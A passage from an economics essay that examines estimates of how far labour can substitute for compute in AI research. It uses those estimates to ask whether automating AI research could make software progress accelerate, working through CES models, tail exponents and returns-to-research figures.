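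This equation also gives a second way to estimate σ, from how staff numbers varied with training compute. Whitfill and Wu use only the price term. If staff grow 2.3-fold a year, as at OpenAI since late 2022, and training compute grows 4.1-fold, the second method gives a very rough σ of about 0.6. The two methods should agree if the model is right.

The estimate for raw compute has a related problem. With K set to T/3, it measures how fast *training* compute per employee grew as compute got cheaper. But companies also trained larger models because larger models worked better and investors were willing to pay for them. The regression attributes all of this growth to prices, which probably makes the estimate of σ too high.

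Accounting for better algorithms would also lower the estimate. If they let a lab run the same experiment with fewer operations, the price of effective compute has fallen faster than the price of chips. Suppose pay rises by 40% a year relative to the price of raw compute, and a σ of 2.58 is correct for raw compute per researcher. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute per researcher grows about 7-fold a year while its price relative to pay falls by a factor of about 4, which implies a σ of about 1.4. This correction doesn't affect frontier-scale experiments, because better algorithms make research and training more efficient by the same factor.

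Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. They note that the raw-compute version has better data, but that if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate of σ, and it did. This test isn't very informative, because their figure for research compute is training compute divided by three. Adding training compute to the equation could therefore change the estimate even if the raw-compute version were correct.

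The ratio of one third may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models, a ratio of nine to one. Part of the 27-fold gap may come from different definitions of training. If the true ratio had always been nine, the estimates of σ would stay the same, since only the constant would change. But if it had risen from a third to nine while pay rose tenfold relative to the price of compute, the estimate for raw compute would be too low by about 1.4, or too high by the same amount if the ratio had instead fallen by the same factor.

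### Whole labs and single experiments

Both figures use a company's total compute and total staff, so even with perfect data they would measure substitution across its whole portfolio, including any switches from one method to another, and not within a single experiment. OpenAI could have a σ of 2.58 even if every one of its experiments needed fixed amounts of compute and labour.

A σ of zero for frontier-scale experiments measures something narrower than the rigidity of the whole portfolio, because Whitfill and Wu treat the advantage of extrapolating from small experiments as fixed. Suppose each researcher can do nothing without the information from one frontier-scale experiment a year, and there are just enough chips for everyone. With ten times the researchers and the same chips, nine in ten would have nothing to work on. But if the extra researchers found a way to get the same information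 from experiments that used a tenth of the compute, progress would rise tenfold. Labour would then have replaced compute, even though the σ between researchers and frontier-scale *information* was still zero.

So the estimate leaves out the choice of technique that makes research flexible in Jones's model. The estimate would be good evidence for a ceiling only if labs couldn't improve their extrapolation with more labour.

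### Estimates from other research

The data on research in general are better. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, studied American research and development from 1968 to 2019, using patent applications as the output. They estimated a CES function together with an equation for how spending divides between capital and labour, and let the productivity of each input change over time. Their two preferred versions gave a σ of 0.79 and 0.76. Simpler versions gave values from 0.74 to 2.53 but fitted the data worse. With productivity growth as the output, their best versions gave about 0.6, and with highly cited patents they found 0.5 to 0.8.

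If AI research had a σ of 0.7 to 0.8 and compute had a weight of two thirds, unlimited labour could speed it up by a factor of only 2.6 to 5. With a weight of one third, which Growiec and colleagues assume for capital in most of their estimates, the factor would be 13 to 81.

This is evidence for the compute bottleneck objection, and it is closer to AI research than an estimate from manufacturing. But the data cover a narrow range of capital per researcher. R&D capital grew by 3.4% a year and R&D labour by 2.1%, so capital per researcher only about doubled in half a century. The measure of capital is also a poor match for compute, because it adds up past R&D investment from the national accounts, which includes researchers' pay as well as equipment. If León-Ledesma and Satchi are right about slow adjustment, estimates like these also understate long-run substitution.

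*The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* (Ekerdt, 2024), a working paper for the US Census Bureau, also found that labour and other inputs are complements in research. It attributes at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to inputs other than labour, which grew much faster than the research workforce. Ekerdt seems to disagree with Growiec and colleagues about which input is scarce. In Ekerdt's account, complementarity slows the growth of ideas because the inputs grow at different rates, and labour is the constraint because it grows more slowly. Growiec and colleagues conclude that capital was the constraint, because researchers became more productive by about 1% a year and capital didn't keep up.

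An older estimate for machine learning was higher. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) compared 151 computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021. It related each model's performance to the compute used and to the skill of the model's authors, inferred from publication records. The estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1 and were slightly above 1 for the tasks with the most data.

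Besiroglu and colleagues' data measure the compute used for the published model, not for the experiments that led to it, so their result supports a Cobb-Douglas function less directly than it seems to. The result suggests that a more skilled team can match the performance of a model that used more compute, but it doesn't show whether the team could have run fewer experiments. Their method also relies on an approximation that is accurate only when σ is near 1, so it could miss a value far from 1.

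Nobody seems to have published an estimate for AI labs since Whitfill and Wu's. Cunningham and colleagues list only that estimate in their September 2026 review of the evidence, and they call it inconclusive. They add that it is still unclear whether larger training runs increase the need for experimental compute.

### Inputs that grew apart

Some critics of low estimates argue that we can reject them without a regression, because compute for AI experiments has grown far more than the number of researchers. If the two were strong complements, labour would have become a severe bottleneck long ago.

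To see how strong this argument is, suppose experimental compute grew 100-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 while research labour grew about 3,000-fold, so that compute per researcher rose about 30,000-fold. In a CES function, the effect of 1% more compute divided by the effect of 1% more labour is

s/(1−s) × (K/L)^ρ

If 1% more compute and 1% more labour would have helped equally in 2025, and σ was 0.7, then 1% more compute would have helped about 85 times as much as 1% more labour in 2012. Doubling the number of researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by less than 1%, which is hard to believe. The share of labs' budgets spent on compute would also have shrunk rapidly since then, which hasn't happened.

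Defenders of a low σ correctly reply that relative prices also changed enormously, so compute per researcher should have risen unless σ was exactly zero. But a σ of 0.7 still implies too small a rise. If pay rose 100-fold relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher would rise 25-fold with a σ of 0.7 and 100-fold with a σ of 1. A 30,000-fold rise implies a σ of a little over 2. This is essentially Whitfill and Wu's calculation for raw compute, and it has the same weakness, since labs had other reasons to buy more compute.

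A better reply is to count frontier-scale experiments instead of raw compute. The size of training runs grew at least as fast as the compute for experiments, so the number of frontier-scale experiments a lab could run may have hardly changed. If labour grew tenfold relative to that number, after allowing for duplicated work, a σ of 0.7 would change the relative effects of the two inputs by a factor of only 2.7. That change is plausible, so the argument from diverging inputs, though strong against a low σ for raw compute, is weak against a low σ for frontier-scale experiments.

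The critics also imagine a lab with OpenAI's chips whose staff think ten times as slowly. They argue that if this lab would progress nearly ten times as slowly, it would be a strange coincidence if staff who thought ten times faster than OpenAI's hardly helped. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights, the slow lab progresses 4.2 times as slowly and the fast one 2.4 times as fast, so the asymmetry is mild. It is extreme only when σ is close to zero, and even then it needn't be a coincidence. A Leontief lab that wants to avoid waste buys just enough compute to keep its researchers busy, so it is always at the point where losing labour would slow it a lot and gaining labour wouldn't help.

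### Automation would reverse the trend

All these estimates come from periods when capital or compute per researcher was rising. If AI systems take over research, labour will become abundant and compute per unit of labour will fall. In a CES function, σ is the same at every ratio of inputs, so an estimate made while the ratio was rising also applies when it falls. With a finite stock of techniques, σ may not be constant, because the known techniques may cover only a limited range of ratios.

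Suppose a lab has three rigid methods. For one unit of progress, the first needs 3 units each of compute and labour, the second needs 10 of compute and 1 of labour, and the third needs 30 of compute and 0.3 of labour. If the lab's labour stays at 30 units while its compute rises from 30 to 300 to 3,000, it moves from the first method to the second and then to the third, and its progress rises from 10 to 30 to 100. An economist would conclude that σ is about 1.

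Then the lab automates its research. Its compute stays at 3,000 while its labour grows:

| Labour | Cobb-Douglas forecast | All three methods still work | Only the third method still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 300 | 316 | 300 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 3,162 | 1,000 | 100 |

If the old methods still work, the lab can go back to them, and the forecast is accurate until labour has grown 100-fold. Beyond that, the lab needs methods that save more compute than any it has used before, and the economist's data don't show whether such methods exist. If the old methods no longer work, perhaps because researchers can't learn enough about today's models from small experiments, even the first increase in labour adds nothing. The same historical data are therefore consistent with both a tenfold gain and no gain.

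Labs used far less compute per researcher in 2014 than they do now, so a large increase in labour would at first only return them to ratios they have worked with before. This is mildly encouraging, but those ratios worked when the largest models were tiny, and researchers have already made many of the discoveries possible with so little compute.

Labs may also be able to adjust easily to having more chips but not to having fewer. A lab with more chips can nearly always use them by running larger experiments or trying more settings. To replace chips with labour, someone has to think of a way to learn the same thing from less computation. The high σ for raw compute could reflect how easily labs use extra chips, in which case it would be a poor guide to what happens when they have too few.

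Davidson pointed out that labour probably grew relative to the number of frontier-scale experiments labs could run, and progress continued. By that measure, the past looks more like a future in which labour grows faster than compute. But total compute was also growing, so labs have never had to find out what much more labour can do with a fixed stock of chips.

### Measuring the reverse case

AI companies may already be producing some of the missing evidence. An AI researcher runs on chips, so the price of its labour relative to experimental compute is the number of operations it needs to do a given amount of work. This price falls as models get more efficient, even if chip prices don't. A lab would then give AI researchers a growing share of its research compute if σ is above 1, a shrinking share if σ is below 1, and the same share if σ is 1.

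OpenAI said that the share going to coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. This seems to suggest a σ above 1, but the AI agents were also getting better and taking over work from people, which would raise their share at any σ. To separate the two effects, we would need to know what OpenAI spent on human researchers, AI researchers and experiments over the same months. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what labs spend on inference for research.

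They suggest some ways to measure substitution more directly. The easiest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with double the researchers, with double the compute, and with double both. In principle, the three answers are enough to calculate σ, the weight on compute and the returns to scale, but they would have to be extremely precise, because doubling the researchers has almost the same effect whether σ is 0.7 or 1. Asking about 1,000 times the researchers would separate the two cases easily, but no manager has experience of that.

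Experiments could cover a much wider range of labour and compute levels. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each, and suggest using AI labour to keep the cost down. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials, and Whitfill and Ho proposed randomising compute budgets.

A trial doesn't need a huge number of AI researchers to imitate abundant labour, because it can cut compute instead. If returns to scale are constant, a team with a hundredth of the compute makes a hundredth of the progress it would make with its full compute and 100 times the labour. With equal weights on the two inputs, the CES function predicts the following progress compared with a team on a full budget:

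| Compute budget | Leontief | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10% | 24% | 28% | 32% |
| One hundredth | 1% | 3.9% | 6% | 10% |
| One thousandth | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 3.2% |

A thousandfold cut in compute would clearly separate the last three columns, while a tenfold cut barely would. The trial would also need some teams with less of both inputs, to check whether returns to scale are constant, and some with less labour but full compute, to estimate the weight on each input. If the results followed one CES curve down to a hundredth of the compute and then dropped sharply, that would suggest the teams had run out of ways to save compute.

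The organisers would have to test each team's improvements on models larger than the team had the compute to train. Otherwise, a low-compute team could score well with changes that help only tiny models. These tests would use a lot of compute, but the organisers could run them once at the end. The tests would also show how often results from small experiments hold for larger models.

The results of such a trial would still reflect the abilities of today's researchers, human or AI. Agents that are poor at choosing experiments would waste a small compute budget, making research look more rigid than it might be with better agents. Repeating the trial with each new generation of models would show whether more capable AI researchers lose less when their compute is cut.

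## Would flexible research be enough for AI progress to speed itself up?

If a trial of this kind showed that AI research as a whole follows a Cobb-Douglas function, extra AI researchers would always speed up progress, even on a fixed stock of chips. But progress could still slow down, because improvements get harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that a feedback loop could overcome this once AI had automated AI research. Better software would let a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would improve the software further.

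The effect of automation depends on how strong this loop is. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if estimates from past research hold and nothing else slows progress, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. With a weaker loop, automation would speed up progress only temporarily.

### The growth equation

Whitfill and Wu describe software progress with an equation from growth economics:

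rate of improvement = θ × S^φ × F^λ

S is the quality of a lab's software, F is the research effort the lab gets from its compute and labour, and θ is a constant. The power φ sets how current software quality affects further improvement. When φ is 1, constant effort improves software by the same percentage every year, but when φ is lower, that percentage shrinks as software gets better. The power λ, as before, allows for duplicated work.

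Now suppose AI can do everything that human researchers do, and the lab has a fixed number of chips. If its software becomes twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers, so labour grows in proportion to S. Research effort then depends on S as well, and we can combine all the powers of S into a single power p:

rate of improvement = constant × S^p

The percentage growth rate is this divided by S, so it is proportional to S^(p−1). Progress accelerates if p is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if p is 1, and slows down if p is below 1. In the long run, p depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour:

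| σ | Research effort as labour grows | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Approaches a ceiling | φ > 1 |
| 1 | Grows as a power of labour | φ + λ × labour's exponent > 1 |
| Above 1 | Grows in proportion to labour | φ + λ > 1 |

Whitfill and Wu find the first condition fairly implausible, because a φ above 1 would mean that a fixed team of human researchers with fixed compute could already make progress accelerate without help from AI. So a σ below 1 would make lasting acceleration very unlikely, but a σ of 1 wouldn't guarantee it.

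For φ below 1, we can combine φ and λ into the *returns to research*, λ/(1−φ), which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort. In the Cobb-Douglas case, progress accelerates if the product of these returns and labour's exponent is above 1.

If φ is 1/3 and λ is 1, returns are 1.5. If labour were the only input to research, p would be 4/3, and each doubling of software quality would raise the growth rate by 26%. If labour instead has an exponent of one third, the returns to labour alone are only 0.5 and p is 2/3, so each doubling lowers the growth rate by 21%, even though research effort has no ceiling.

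### How heavy the tails must be

In Jones's model, labour's exponent is α/(α+β), where α and β are the tail exponents for progress per unit of labour and per unit of compute. If the returns to research are above 1, the condition for acceleration becomes

α > β / (returns − 1)

With returns of 1.5, α must be more than twice β. A lower exponent means a heavier tail, so ideas that save a lot of compute must be much more common than ideas that save a lot of labour.

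| Returns to research | Labour's exponent must exceed | α must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 5 × β |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 2 × β |
| 1.9 | 0.53 | 1.1 × β |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.5 × β |

Jones's main example, with an α of 5 and a β of 2.5, is on the boundary when the returns are 1.5, so software would improve at a steady percentage rate. If a lab's research is Cobb-Douglas and it spends two thirds of its research budget on compute, its β is twice its α, and its progress would accelerate only with returns above 3. Acceleration is harder in Houthakker's model because its projects have limited capacity. With returns of 1.5 and a β of 1, α would have to exceed 4 instead of 2.

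The condition also assumes that the Cobb-Douglas formula keeps holding as labour grows, but a fixed stock of techniques covers only a limited range of input ratios. If the search for techniques needs only labour, and their number grows in step with it, the loop at first gets stronger, because more labour also brings better techniques. In Jones's main example, labour's exponent in effect rises from 0.67 to 0.8, so progress accelerates when returns are 1.5.

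But a lab that starts with 500 techniques and equal inputs reaches the end of the range once its labour has grown about 63-fold. After that, progress slows down, because research effort grows only as fast as the highest b the lab has found, which grows as labour to the power 1/β (here 0.4). The acceleration would last only if β were below the returns to research, however high α was. If every new technique also needed an experiment of a fixed size, a lab with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep accelerating at all.

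### Estimates of the returns

Ho and Whitfill estimated the returns to research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared the pace of software progress in each field with the growth in published papers, which they used as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are wide, at 1.07 to 3.2 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.1 and 0.38 to 2.7 for the other two fields.

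They also made a calculation from OpenAI's own inputs. If software improves at a steady percentage rate, the returns equal the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. In continuous annual rates, Ho and Whitfill put software growth at 1.1, which is about threefold a year, growth in compute spending at 1.3, and staff growth at 0.85. They gave compute an exponent of 0.67, based on its share of research spending. Research effort then grew at

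0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

and the returns were 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. That figure is for a lab whose compute and labour both grow. If only labour grows, we have to multiply it by labour's exponent of one third, which gives 0.32. The same adjustment lowers the central estimates based on papers to between 0.4 and 0.6. Only the very top of the range for language models remains above 1.

Faster software progress wouldn't be enough to change this result. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software progress is tenfold a year when all parts of model development are counted. With that figure, the lab calculation gives returns of 2.0, or 0.67 if compute is fixed.

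Ho and Whitfill have doubts about their own data. Papers on language models leave out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in the Transformer, which came largely from work on computer vision. A calculation based on one lab leaves out academic research, whose inputs probably grew more slowly, so the true returns may be higher. But some past software gains probably depended on growing compute, which would make the returns lower for a lab with fixed chips.

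Chan and colleagues' forecast of a tenfold speed-up relies on the averages from the three fields, which are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for 1−φ. They take 4.5 months as the time for the first doubling of software quality, and find that about nine doublings are needed. In their calculation, labour has an exponent of 1. A lower exponent changes the result drastically:

| Labour's exponent | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
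|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% shorter | 17 months |
| 2/3 | 5% longer | 4 years |
| 1/3 | 46% longer | 23 years |

A λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but hope that the ratio of λ to 1−φ is more reliable than either number alone. If λ were 1 and the ratio stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up in the first row would take about 23 months.

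### Cheaper experiments and better researchers

These calculations assume that better software doesn't reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would be true if experiments had to grow along with the best models. If each doubling of software quality halved that compute, the lab could double both its experiments and its AI researchers. Research effort would then grow in proportion to software quality at any σ, even zero, and progress would accelerate whenever the returns were above 1.

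AI progress could speed itself up even if better software cuts only part of the compute each experiment needs. With returns of 1.5 and a labour exponent of one third, progress accelerates if each doubling of software quality cuts compute per experiment by more than about 30% when σ is 1, or more than about 37% when σ is below 1. Because these thresholds are so close, the size of the cut matters more in this example than whether σ is 1 or somewhat lower.

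AI researchers may become more capable as well as more numerous. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that models in which AI only gets cheaper to run describe a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. If each doubling of software quality quadrupled effective labour instead of doubling it, returns of 1.5 and a labour exponent of one third would be just enough for steady growth.

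However, greater capability can't make up for slow gains in efficiency if research has the structure assumed in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Under that structure, acceleration requires the returns to each to be above 1, and the central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. If we add experiments, which the paper leaves out, through a Cobb-Douglas function with a labour exponent of one third, the estimates fall to 1.15 and 0.36. The returns to efficiency would then be much too low for acceleration, which would require a labour exponent above 0.93.

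### How much must each new model help?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop without choosing a value for σ. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They also assume that software quality and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which puts the returns to research at 1. Given these figures, each extra point has to raise research effort by about 15% for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

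They compare this with a rough estimate of the current figure. The index rose by 16 points between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and its more recent Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point. To reach 15% per point, Claude would have had to make them more than nine times as productive.

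Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising. An average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have been worth 19%.

However, making researchers four times as productive doesn't make research four times as fast. If labour has a Cobb-Douglas exponent of one third, research effort rises by only 59%, or 3% per point. Even in the more favourable case, the 19% gain raises research effort by only 6%.

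The paper's data also allow an estimate based on spending. Research effort responds to capability in proportion to the share of research spending used to run AI researchers. Older estimates of how far a better model can replace extra inference compute imply that, if this share were 100%, each one-point gain in capability would raise research effort by about 15% to 30%. Reaching the 15% threshold would therefore require spending at least half of the research budget, and perhaps all of it, on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is probably still low.

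### A burst of progress without acceleration

Automation could have a dramatic effect even if the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration. If automation suddenly multiplied labour by 1,000 in the Cobb-Douglas lab with a φ of 1/3, a λ of 1 and a labour exponent of one third, the lab's software would start improving ten times as fast. The growth rate would then fall with each doubling, but it wouldn't return to its old level until the software was 1,000 times as good. If software had been improving threefold a year before automation, reaching that point would take about two and a half years, compared with more than six at the old rate.

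With a CES function that has a ρ of −0.2 and equal weights, the same increase in labour would also make progress ten times as fast at first. But the growth rate would return to its old level once the software was about 87 times as good, because research effort would be approaching its ceiling.

A strong loop would also be limited by how quickly labs can build new models. When p is above 1, the growth equation implies that software quality becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this can happen only if the time taken by each round of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. If each round takes a fixed time, progress can still be faster than exponential, but software quality stays finite at every date.

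In Chan and colleagues' forecast, the third doubling of software quality already takes only 2.6 months, while a frontier training run can take three months or more. Labs might avoid the wait by repeatedly improving the same model through post-training, or by shortening runs with more efficient training methods. Chan and colleagues are unsure how far either approach can go.
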